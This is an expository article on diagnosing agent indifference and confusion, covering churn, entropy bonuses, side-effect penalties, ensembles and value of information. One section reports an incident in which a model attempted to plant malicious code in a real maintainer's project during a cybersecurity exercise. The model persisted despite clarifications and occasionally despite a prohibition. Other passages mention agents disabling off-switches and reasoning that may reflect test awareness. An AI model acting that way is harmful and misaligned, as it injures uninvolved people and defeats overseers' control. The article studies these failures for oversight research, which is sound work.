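Churn is a difference between an agent before and after an update. A frozen agent gets no more updates, so under a greedy policy it always takes the same action in the same state. The 10% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a frozen agent wavers. In a preliminary experiment with another type of agent, Schaul and colleagues found that churn fell to zero as the learning rate gradually did.

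If an agent's preferred action in some state kept flipping until the end of training, the frozen policy's choice there depends on which update came last. This is harmless in a true tie. But if noise hid a real difference in value, the agent may be stuck with the worse action, taking it every time without visibly wavering.

A frozen agent can also jitter as it moves between similar states, for the reasons discussed earlier. A network whose ranking of actions changes after a slight adjustment to its weights may plausibly also be sensitive to slight changes in its input, but the churn study didn't test this.

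Later work has found that churn can damage learning. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) reports that changes in an agent's values and changes in its policy amplify each other and bias what it learns, and that reducing these changes improved performance in a range of tasks. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* that churn gets worse as agents lose their ability to adapt to new tasks.

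The damage can outlast training. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a task in which an agent must navigate several rooms, and the best route goes through the bottom one. An agent trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm) learned to avoid the bottom room because its value network had generalised badly, an error sometimes called value churn. It ended up always heading for the top rooms, even when random disturbances had pushed it closer to the better route. A variant that evaluated each policy for longer before changing it found the bottom route. Because the PPO agent consistently chose the top rooms, an overseer who looked only for wavering would probably miss its mistake.

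### When training rewards randomness

Unlike churn, which is a by-product of learning, an entropy bonus deliberately encourages randomness. Huang and colleagues expected agents trained with such a bonus to stay purposeful in critical states. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) showed that the bonus can have the opposite effect.

Their simplest example has two steps. The agent first chooses a number between −1 and 1. Any negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, the agent chooses again and gets a reward of 1 if its number is within 0.1 of zero, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, every number earns −1. The agent should therefore choose a negative number first and then a number close to zero.

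With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the calculation changes. If an agent spreads its choices evenly over a range of numbers, its entropy is the natural logarithm of the width of that range. In the good state it must stay within a range of width 0.2, while in the bad state it can use the full width of 2:

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | −1 |
| Entropy bonus | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
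| Total | −0.61 | −0.31 |

The bad state now has the higher total. After discounting by 0.99, the first move toward the good state is worth −0.603 and the first move toward the bad state is worth −0.304. Under the softmax rule, the agent would pick the good half of the range 43% of the time and the bad half 57%. One option leads to a reward of 1 and the other to −1, even though the agent's behavior looks like ordinary wavering between two similar options.

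The example also shows how an overseer can misread the value gap. Because the agent's action values include future entropy bonuses, they differ by only 0.3, in favour of the wrong action. The overseer needs values that count reward alone, which differ by about 2 in favour of the right action.

In practice the result was worse than a near-even split. An agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular method that uses an entropy bonus, settled firmly on the bad half. SAC's policy here was a bell curve, which can't easily cover both halves in the right proportions. An agent trained with PPO and no entropy bonus chose the good half.

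In this case, reducing the bonus's weight below about 0.87 would put the good state ahead. But for any positive weight, some reward for the bad state brings the problem back. Zhang and colleagues also proved, more generally, that in tasks with continuous actions, adding suitable states can make the entropy-seeking policy at a chosen state follow any distribution without changing the policy that earns the most reward. More training would not help, because the agent is correctly optimising the wrong objective. The proof doesn't show how common such situations are in real tasks.

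Their control experiments suggest that the problem also occurs outside artificial examples. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) and controlling a four-legged robot. It could fly the quadrotor with simplified controls but failed when it had to set the speed of each rotor. In one state the vehicle was about to leave the path, and only a small range of steering and braking commands would bring it back. The values that included entropy were higher for a broad region of other commands, and SAC steered further off course. A second set of values, learned from the same data without the entropy bonus, was highest in the right region.

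SAC and PPO differ in many respects besides entropy, so comparing them doesn't prove much about the cause. Zhang and colleagues ran a better test by changing SAC itself. They had it use the reward-only values wherever the two sets differed significantly, and this mostly corrected its behaviour with both the vehicle and the quadrotor. Adjusting the entropy weight automatically, by the same amount in all states, helped in some of the difficult tasks but did not beat PPO.

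The bonus also has benefits. SAC beat PPO at three other tasks, including the one-legged Hopper. At one point in training, the bonus made the robot lean forward, a risky move that scored poorly on the reward-only values at the time but led to better hopping later. In a task that involved getting round a wall, PPO got stuck in front of it, while SAC found a way past.

Designers can also add randomness selectively. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) wanted separately trained agents to behave alike. With standard training, agents with similar scores could move quite differently. Of three that learned to make a simulated cheetah run, one started with a small hop, another walked first and the third started with a larger hop. This variety may be harmless, since many tasks have several good solutions.

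Hussing and colleagues train two value networks side by side and raise the temperature in states where the networks disagree. Across 18 control tasks, this made the policies from separate runs about 100 times more similar by a standard measure of divergence, with little loss of performance at moderate settings. But an agent trained this way acts most randomly where its value estimates are least certain, so its wavering may well reflect confusion rather than the harmless tie that a spread-out policy is usually taken to show. They note that the disagreement can take a long time to disappear.

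They also found that too much randomness can corrupt the estimates. In a small test, an agent with data on only part of the range of possible actions learned to act near a real peak in the reward when the entropy weight was 0.1. At 0.15, it considered a wider range, including actions it had no data on, and drifted towards ones whose values it had greatly overestimated.

### Language-model agents

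Language-model agents usually run with fixed weights, so churn can't explain why repeated runs differ. Much of their variation seems harmless. In Yagubyan's experiments, the agents' final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Differences in the details of tool calls had no significant link with success, and many were as minor as "Alice" versus "alice". But those details can include the recipient of an email or the date of a meeting, and an average over a small set of simulated tasks can't rule out a rare but serious mistake.

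Comparing whole runs can also make wavering look more widespread than it is. Once two runs diverge, the agent faces different situations, where different actions may be appropriate. Counting distinct sequences can also exaggerate wavering, because one extra step makes two otherwise identical runs count as different. *GraphACM* (2026) avoids this by merging equivalent states from several runs and comparing the actions the agent took in each merged state. An overseer can use this comparison to find the decisions on which the agent actually wavers, and estimate the value gap only for those.

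Here too, an agent can behave consistently and still fail. Mehta found that taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, because the agent often made the same early mistake and then repeated the same wrong steps in each run. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, the agent followed at most two distinct sequences of actions in ten runs and its majority answer was wrong. These questions accounted for 61% of the errors made by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent of the four models.

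## Can an agent's indifference itself be dangerous?

An agent with perfectly accurate value estimates can be indifferent between two actions even though one of them does serious damage. This is possible because a trained agent calculates the value gap between actions using its own reward, which may leave out things the overseer cares about.

### A tie in whose values?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) argues that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" about the rest. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything the robot might damage.

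Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for the delivery and can take either of two equally fast routes. The right-hand route goes through the vase. The overseer also values the delivery at 10, but counts a broken vase as a loss of 8:

| Route | Value to the robot | Value to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Left, clear | 10 | 10 |
| Right, through the vase | 10 | 2 |
| Value gap | 0 | 8 |

If the robot splits its choices evenly, the overseer loses 4 per trip on average. More training would not help, because the robot's estimate of a zero gap is correct. More rollouts would not help either if the overseer scored them with the robot's reward.

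A robot can do more damage when it slightly prefers the harmful route than when the two routes are tied. If the clear route took one extra step and each step carried a penalty of 0.1, a robot with a temperature near zero would break the vase every time. An overseer who looked only for wavering would notice the tie but miss this more destructive robot.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a test with this structure. In a small grid representing a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Agents trained on the goal alone averaged 0.8 on a scale where 0 means knocking the dish off and 1 means leaving it, so they seem to have knocked it off about a fifth of the time. The average covers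 20 training runs, so it doesn't show whether individual agents wavered or a few always knocked the dish off.

### Objectives that saturate

A Go program that maximises only its chance of winning gains nothing from a bigger margin. Once it is far ahead, a move that gives away ten points may have the same 99.9% chance of winning as the best move, so the program may play either. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, became known for such slack moves. They are harmless if only the win matters and the 99.9% estimate is accurate. But an overseer who cares about the margin loses ten points, and if the estimate is wrong, the program may have given away points it needed to win.

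An objective can saturate at the bottom of its scale too, as with Labarta and colleagues' agent, which was often failing every rollout already.

Task success, the usual measure for language-model agents, also saturates. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a message without knowing which email the user meant. An automatic checker may still mark the task complete. The paper introduces 201 test tasks and scores such unauthorised changes separately from success.

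Damage may also appear in only some runs, which is why *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) argues against auditing agents with a single run. If an agent takes the damaging option 10% of the time, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it. An overseer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Wrong estimates in unfamiliar states

The agent's estimates can be wrong even when its reward is exactly right. Amodei and colleagues warn that a learning system may make bad decisions without any outward sign when its situation differs from its training. For example, a cleaning robot trained in offices may have learned strategies that are dangerous on a factory floor. If its training included no exposed power cables, its value network may rate a route across one the same as a clear route.

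In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) consider such gaps inevitable because no practical model captures every aspect of a complex environment. Rewriting the reward does not fix them. Rollouts can expose the error because they record what happens instead of what the network predicts, but only if the sandbox contains the cable and models what it does.

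### Scoring the options with other values

The most direct remedy is for the overseer to recompute the gap using their own values. The overseer records everything that might matter in each rollout (broken objects, deleted files, delays) and scores the records. If old rollouts were recorded in enough detail, the overseer can rescore them without running new ones.

An overseer who is unsure of the right values can write down several plausible reward functions and take the largest gap:

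largest gap(s) = max over i of |Qᵢ(s, A) − Qᵢ(s, B)|

Here Qᵢ is the action value under the i-th reward function, with the agent's own policy choosing the later steps. The state is a harmless tie only if the largest gap is too small to matter. For the robot with the box, a function that counts only deliveries gives a gap of 0, and one that also counts breakages gives 8, so the overseer should not dismiss the state as a harmless tie. The functions need common units, or one could decide the result just because its numbers are on a larger scale.

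This works only if at least one function includes the vase. Adding more functions makes that more likely, but also causes more false alarms, because almost any two actions differ in some respect. Inverse Reward Design can generate candidates automatically by considering alternative reward functions that fit the designers' reward in the training environment. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it assumes the designers' reward was correct there. If the training rooms contained vases and the reward ignored them, the method would not correct the omission.

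### Can the agent undo it?

An overseer who can't list everything that matters can ask whether the agent could reverse each action. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance outcomes, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ below 1, more distant states are less reachable, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

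The simplest penalty is 1 − R(x; y), where x is the current state and y is a baseline state, such as the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues call this unreachability. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase or a hundred. A task can also require irreversible changes, as when a robot breaks eggs to make an omelette.

Relative reachability instead measures how many possibilities the agent has closed off. It averages the loss of reachability over all states:

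d(x; y) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(y; s) − R(x; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s, and |S| is the number of states. Suppose a state records only which vases are broken, and γ is 1. Breaking one vase makes half of the states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking k vases gives 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The penalty grows with the damage, but the penalties for ten and a hundred broken vases differ by less than 0.001.

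The agent then maximises its task reward minus β times the penalty, where β is a weight the designers choose. With a suitable β, the agent can still make the omelette because the reward outweighs the penalty. When two actions earn exactly the same task reward, the penalty can determine the choice without reducing that reward.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues compared the current state with the starting state, with the state that would exist if the agent had never acted (the inaction baseline), and with the state that would exist if it had skipped only its latest action (stepwise inaction). Besides the sushi restaurant, they used two other small grids. In Vase, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Box, which comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), has a short route that pushes a box irretrievably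 into a corner and a slightly longer one that leaves it movable. A score of 1 is ideal and 0 is the unwanted behaviour:

| Penalty and baseline (discounted) | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | good | good | 0 |
| Relative reachability, starting state | 0 | good | good |
| Relative reachability, inaction | good | 0 | good |
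| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | good | good | good |

When the penalty used the starting state as its baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, since eating is irreversible. When the baseline was inaction, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken without the agent. Both penalties made the agent behave worse than it did with no penalty.

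Stepwise inaction avoided these failures but has other problems. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the penalty ignores any damage the crash would have caused anyway, such as spilled coffee. The exact calculation compares all pairs of states, which is impractical outside tiny grids. It also gives every state equal weight, although people care about some far more than others. Measures of change depend on how designers describe the environment. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which may count as constant or as constantly changing.

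### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions and asks how far an action changes the agent's ability to earn each of them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

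The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, Qᵢ is the best value the agent could achieve under the i-th auxiliary function, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each penalty term is the difference in value between acting and doing nothing, measured by an auxiliary function rather than the agent's own objective.

Suppose three auxiliary functions have values of 5, 4 and 6 if the robot does nothing, and breaking the vase reduces the first to 0. The penalty is 5 and the scale is 15, so with λ at 0.67 the robot loses about 0.22. If the clear route has no penalty, a robot with a temperature of 0.05 takes it 99% of the time. At a temperature of 1 it takes that route only 56% of the time, so a very random agent may need a stronger penalty.

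Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary functions at random, without telling the agent what counts as damage. This can work because the same damage interferes with many goals. In tests on five small grids, an ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. A version of AUP that planned ahead with a perfect model of the environment passed all five tests. In one set of trials, five random functions were enough.

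A version without the model still disabled the off-switch. It compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, after which it could still disable the switch. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, the penalty is only 1, whereas it would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with being shut down. Damage that takes several steps to unfold can escape the penalty in the same way.

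AUP has also worked in larger environments. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a set of games in which patterns of cells grow and die, and judged that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could handle such settings. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tested AUP there with a single auxiliary function, learned from random exploration. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells that its reward ignored, and compared it with an agent trained by PPO without a penalty:

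| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A simpler penalty for any change to the grid protected the green cells better in two of the three static tasks, but lowered the reward. Where new cells appeared at random, the agent trained with this penalty usually earned no reward. AUP is sensitive to its settings, and when λ was too large, the agent stopped moving. AUP also penalises changes that increase the agent's abilities, which discourages it from avoiding shutdown but can discourage useful improvements too.

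These methods are harder to apply to language-model agents, which rarely have auxiliary value functions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP by using scores from other evaluators, such as smaller models, and adjusting the penalty's strength as violations occur. A general measure of impact can still miss what matters to people. For example, an email sent to the wrong person may hardly affect what an agent can do next, yet cause more harm than a deleted file.

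### Changing only the feature that matters

An overseer can also test directly whether an agent takes a feature into account. The overseer saves the agent's situation and makes two copies that differ only in that feature, such as one with a vase on the right-hand route and one with a paper cup of the same size in its place. The overseer then runs the agent many times from each copy and compares its choices.

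If the robot takes the right-hand route half the time in both copies, the vase has little or no influence on its choice. If it goes right half the time with the cup and almost never with the vase, it takes the vase into account. With 100 runs per copy, the margin of error for the difference between the two rates is at most about 14 percentage points.

The overseer should first check that the agent can detect the change. A robot whose camera can't distinguish a vase from a cup will treat them alike whatever its reward. Changing something known to affect the agent's choices, such as the length of one route, also helps. If that makes no difference either, the test may be faulty.

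The check is most sensitive when the agent wavers. Suppose a robot follows the softmax rule, and the vase lowers the value of the right-hand route by an amount equal to the temperature. A robot that went right 50% of the time will now do so 27% of the time, but one that went right 99% of the time will still do so 97% of the time, a change the overseer could easily miss. If an agent with a strong preference doesn't change its choice, the feature may still affect its decision, but too little to outweigh the preference.

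### The AISI replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a check of this kind after an incident in July 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was attempting a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve data from a simulated network. In one run, it tried to insert malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) reports that the attempted attack caused no real-world harm.

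*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. The simulation started just before the attack, from a summary of the model's work so far. AISI added between 0 and 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. It ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, and separately asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

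After about four clarifications, the model usually said that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Even with all 16, it still prepared for or attempted an attack in every run.

The model chose to attack every time, so it wasn't wavering, and an overseer watching for split choices would have seen nothing unusual. It strongly favoured attacking over stopping, so the result doesn't show indifference between the two. The model was insensitive to the maintainer's interests, which carried too little weight to change its choice. With only 25 runs, the true rate of stopping at 16 clarifications could still be as high as about 11%.

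An explicit instruction had much more effect. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. Since the edits could change the model's behaviour, its lack of response to the facts about the maintainer is more significant. Three attacks despite a direct prohibition are still worrying, although Järviniemi and colleagues note that such limits would normally appear in the instructions from the user or developer.

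Ignorance can't fully explain the attacks, since the model often gave the right answer when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. Its invalid arguments about the maintainer all supported the claim that the person was simulated. The researchers rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its choices. Anthropic notes on its alignment blog that a model that fails to recognise a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and acts anyway.

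Five other models also frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. For three of them, this mismatch between answers and actions nearly disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real. A later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack, but its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, which may explain part of the improvement.

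## Does disagreement among several models show that the agent is confused?

Disagreement among several models suggests confusion if they disagree about which action is worth more. If they only choose different actions, they may be breaking a tie in different ways. Agreement doesn't prove that the models are right, because models that learned from the same data can make the same mistake.

An ensemble is a group of models trained in slightly different ways, and each model in it is called a member. Members tend to give similar answers where training data is plentiful, but they often differ where it is scarce because their answers then depend on incidental differences in training. Comparing their answers is therefore useful for finding questions that the training data doesn't settle.

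### How to build an ensemble

The most direct way to build an ensemble is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights. Disagreement then shows which outputs depend on the starting weights. Designers can also train each network on a different random sample of the data, so that disagreement shows which outputs rest on only a few examples. Either way, training ten networks takes roughly ten times as much computation as training one.

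Members may still agree by accident in situations that none of them has seen. Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, use a method that makes this less likely. Each member's action value is the sum of two networks:

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β pₖ(s, a)

The network pₖ has random weights that never change, and β sets its influence. Training adjusts only fₖ, so that the sum fits the data. In familiar states, fₖ learns to compensate for the random part. In unfamiliar states, fₖ has had little data to learn this from, so the differences between the members' random parts still make their values differ.

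Dropout takes less computation than training several separate networks. It switches off random units in a single network, so repeated passes give different answers. A variant called Masksembles uses a small, fixed set of switch-off patterns and lets designers choose how much the patterns overlap. Models built this way share many of their weights, so they may share errors too.

Few organisations can afford to train a large language model several times, so an overseer will more often sample several answers from one model. This shows how much that model's answers vary, but not what a differently trained model would answer. The overseer can also compare models from different developers, for instance to find written principles that the models interpret differently.

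*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 papers with its own experiments, covers several partial substitutes for retraining a language model. Researchers can train several small sets of add-on weights for the same model. They can also put the model's earlier answers into the prompt and check whether its later answers change. If the model has learned that two answers are equally good, including one of them in the prompt should not affect the next answer. If it does, the model probably lacks knowledge.

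### Splitting the entropy

The entropy of an ensemble's average prediction has two parts, and a short derivation separates them. Suppose there are K members, and member k gives outcome y a probability of pₖ(y). Let p̄(y) be the average of these probabilities. The total entropy is

H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(y) log₂ p̄(y) = −(1/K) Σₖ Σ pₖ(y) log₂ p̄(y)

The second form follows because p̄ is the average of the pₖ. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual members leaves

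H(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ) = (1/K) Σₖ Σ pₖ(y) log₂ (pₖ(y)/p̄(y))

The right-hand side measures how far the members' predictions lie from the group average. It is zero if they all make the same prediction. Its name is mutual information, because it is also the number of bits that someone would learn about the outcome, on average, from finding out which member was right. So

total entropy = average member entropy + mutual information

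Suppose the members of an ensemble predict whether an obstacle blocks the hospital robot's corridor A:

| Members' probability that A is blocked | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half 90%, half 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Half 100%, half 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Researchers usually interpret the average member entropy as irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty, like that of a fair coin toss, and the mutual information as reducible (epistemic) uncertainty, or confusion.

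This reading has drawn much criticism. The split depends on which models are in the ensemble. As Lin and colleagues point out, an ensemble with a single member has zero mutual information, so the formula treats everything the model doesn't know as irreducible noise. A deployed language model is normally a single model.

Mutual information can also be small when the ensemble knows almost nothing. Suppose the members' probabilities for a blocked corridor are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The total entropy is 1 bit, made up of 0.72 bits of average member entropy and only 0.28 bits of mutual information. The mutual information is a fair measure of how much knowing the true rate of blockages would help predict a single trip, but it poorly reflects the members' ignorance of that rate.

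A more serious problem for an overseer is that "irreducible" may only mean that more training would not help. If an obstacle blocked corridor A on half of the robot's training trips, every member of the ensemble will have learned a probability of 50%. The mutual information is zero because the members agree, yet the robot could settle the question by looking down the corridor. Lin and colleagues similarly note that an agent can sometimes reduce the noise from an unreliable tool by repeating a query or checking another source. An ensemble is therefore much better at detecting gaps in training than at detecting missing facts about the present situation.

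### Actions or values?

The entropy formula was designed for predictions about the world, but an overseer could also apply it to the members' action probabilities. It would then measure how much those probabilities differ between members. In a true tie, half of the members might always take corridor A and the other half always corridor B. The mutual information would be 1 bit, the highest possible for two actions, even though both corridors are equally good. In the confusion case, every member might have learned that the obstacle is equally likely to be in either corridor, and so choose each corridor with probability one half. The mutual information would then be zero, even though a wrong choice carries a penalty of 10.

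Comparing the members' action values is safer than comparing their choices. If every member estimates that A and B are equally good, it doesn't matter that they choose differently. If some estimate that A is much better and others that B is, at least some of them are wrong about something important.

The overseer should look at how much the models disagree about the difference in value between the two actions, not just about the value of one action. Suppose one model values A at 10 and B at 8, while another values A at 4 and B at 2. They disagree about how well the robot will do, but both prefer A by 2, so settling their disagreement would not change the choice.

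### The value of information

The value of information measures whether it would. It is how much better the agent could expect to do if it learned which of its hypotheses was true before acting:

value of information = E[max Q(a)] − max E[Q(a)]

E is the average over the hypotheses, and max is taken over the actions. The first term is the expected result if the agent learns the truth before choosing, and the second is the expected result if it has to choose now. The difference can't be negative, since an agent that learned the truth could always ignore it.

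With two actions, the formula has a simpler form. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. If D is the value of A minus the value of B under a given hypothesis, then

value of information = ½ (E|D| − |E[D]|)

The value of the information is zero unless D is positive under some hypotheses and negative under others. The predicted outcomes may be much better under some hypotheses than others, but the information is useful for this decision only if it could change which action is best.

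The three corridor cases, which had the same entropy and the same value gap, now come apart:

| Case | Expected value after learning the truth | Expected value of choosing now | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Confusion | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Conflict with fixed weights | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In the confusion case, a robot that knows where the obstacle is takes the clear corridor and gets 10 every time. In the conflict case, there is nothing to find out, so the expected value stays at 5. An overseer could mistakenly enter speed and safety into the formula as two hypotheses, and the formula would then give 5. This would be wrong because the designers want both, so there is no single true objective to discover.

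The result changes if the robot is unsure what weights the designers want. Suppose safety should count for either 80% or 20% of the total, with equal probability. Corridor A, the fast one, is then worth 2 or 8, and corridor B is worth 8 or 2. Choosing now yields 5 on average, while asking first yields 8, so the answer is worth 3. This robot has conflicting objectives and is also confused about how to weigh them.

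If a camera identifies the blocked corridor correctly 90% of the time, a robot that relies on the camera can expect 9 instead of 5. The camera is worth 4, minus whatever the robot loses by stopping to look.

The same quantity appears in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper on when a robot gains by deferring to a person. The robot can act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait for a person who can switch it off. If the robot is uncertain of the action's value u and decides alone, it can expect max(E[u], 0). If the person knows u and permits the action only when u is positive, the robot can expect E[max(u, 0)] by waiting. The difference is the value of the information in the person's decision. If u is equally likely to be 10 or −10, the robot gains 5 on average by waiting. A robot that is certain of u gains nothing by waiting, and it can lose if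 the person often makes mistakes.

### Calculating it from an ensemble

An overseer can treat each member of an ensemble as a hypothesis. The estimate is the average of the members' highest action values, minus the highest of the average action values. This works if the members represent the relevant possibilities, but not if they all hold the same mixed belief:

| Case | What the members do | Disagreement about actions | Value of information across members | True value of information |
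|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | Half always take A, half always take B | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Tie | All toss a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confusion | Half are sure A is clear, half are sure B is clear | 1 bit | 5 | 5 |
| Confusion | All give each corridor a 50% chance of being clear | 0 | 0 | 5 |

For the last row, the overseer must list the two possible positions of the obstacle and calculate the action values for each. Lin and colleagues note that classical decision theory assumes an explicit model of the environment, which language-model agents generally lack. The overseer of such an agent may have to list the hypotheses by hand. For example, if a user asks an agent to email Alice and the address book contains two Alices, the overseer can run some rollouts in which the first is the intended recipient and others in which the second is.

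Noise in the estimates makes the value of information look too high. If two actions are equally valuable, and each of ten members estimates each action's value with independent bell-curve noise of standard deviation 1, the calculation gives about 0.39 on average instead of 0. As with the value gap, the overseer should compare the result with the smallest difference that matters rather than with zero.

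### A driving agent that brakes when its members disagree

Hoel and colleagues tested an ensemble in a simulated road junction. A car had to cross a road carrying one to four other vehicles. A quarter of those vehicles stopped at the junction, and the rest drove on regardless. The agent chose four times a second whether to go, give way, or follow one of the other vehicles. It earned 1 for getting across and −1 for a collision, with small penalties for jerky driving.

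The ensemble had ten members with fixed random parts. Each new experience had a 50% chance of entering each member's memory, so the members learned from different data. For each action, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the members' values by their mean. In ordinary test drives, this ratio averaged about 0.04 for the chosen action and stayed below 0.15 in 99% of cases, so they set a limit of 0.2. The agent took the action with the highest average value among those below the limit. If every action exceeded the limit, the agent gave way and could brake twice as hard as usual.

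Without the limit, the trained agent had occasional collisions in the 100 test drives. In one collision, it braked too late, and the members' disagreement rose sharply during the mistake. With the limit, it had no collisions in the same drives, although the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The researchers then made the other vehicles drive at up to 20 metres per second, when none had gone faster than 12 in training. The limit prevented most of the resulting collisions, and the agent used its fallback more often as the traffic got faster.

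These results are encouraging because disagreement revealed mistakes that were not visible in the average values. In one drive with a vehicle approaching at 20 metres per second, the action values implied that the car would get across in time, but the agent braked because the members disagreed. Hoel and colleagues did not compare the agent with one that braked equally often at random, so some of the benefit may come from braking more often.

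Their ratio also becomes very large when the mean is close to zero, and adding a constant to every action value changes it without changing any decision. It measures disagreement about one action at a time, so it can be high even when all the models prefer the same action. These flaws matter little if the fallback is safe and has little downside, as is usually true of giving way at a junction. They would matter more to an overseer who wanted to know why the agent was uncertain.

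### Uncertainty measures for PPO agents

An ensemble can work well with one training method and badly with another. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) compares several types of ensemble in agents trained with PPO. A PPO agent has a policy network, which chooses actions, and a value network, which estimates the value of each state. The researchers measured disagreement among several versions of each network.

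They expected entropy to be a poor measure of uncertainty because a low probability for the most likely action could simply mean that two actions are equivalent, and because an entropy bonus in training also affects the measured entropy.

To test the measures, they checked how well each one could distinguish familiar states from unfamiliar ones. In four simulations of moving bodies, they created unfamiliar states by altering gravity, friction or the size of body parts. In four Atari games, they used recordings of advanced levels that the agents had never reached. The table gives the results for the games, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

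| Measure | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | Berzerk | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy (best result of any method) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Disagreement about actions, Masksembles | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Disagreement about state value, Masksembles | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Entropy was no better than guessing, while disagreement worked fairly well in three of the four games. Masksembles also scored between 0.70 and 0.88 in the simulations of moving bodies. Ordinary dropout was much less reliable, reaching 0.93 in one game but only 0.31 for the four-legged Ant, where the members disagreed more in familiar states than in unfamiliar ones.

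Ensembles of four separate networks did badly, mainly because the agents never learned their tasks. In Ant, they earned a reward of about 990, compared with 5,190 for a normal PPO agent and 4,880 for Masksembles. PPO is designed to train an agent on its own recent behaviour, but each network here was also trained on the behaviour of the other three. Bykovets and colleagues suspect that this caused the failure. An overseer who wants the networks' outputs to be independent may therefore need to train each network on its own experience.

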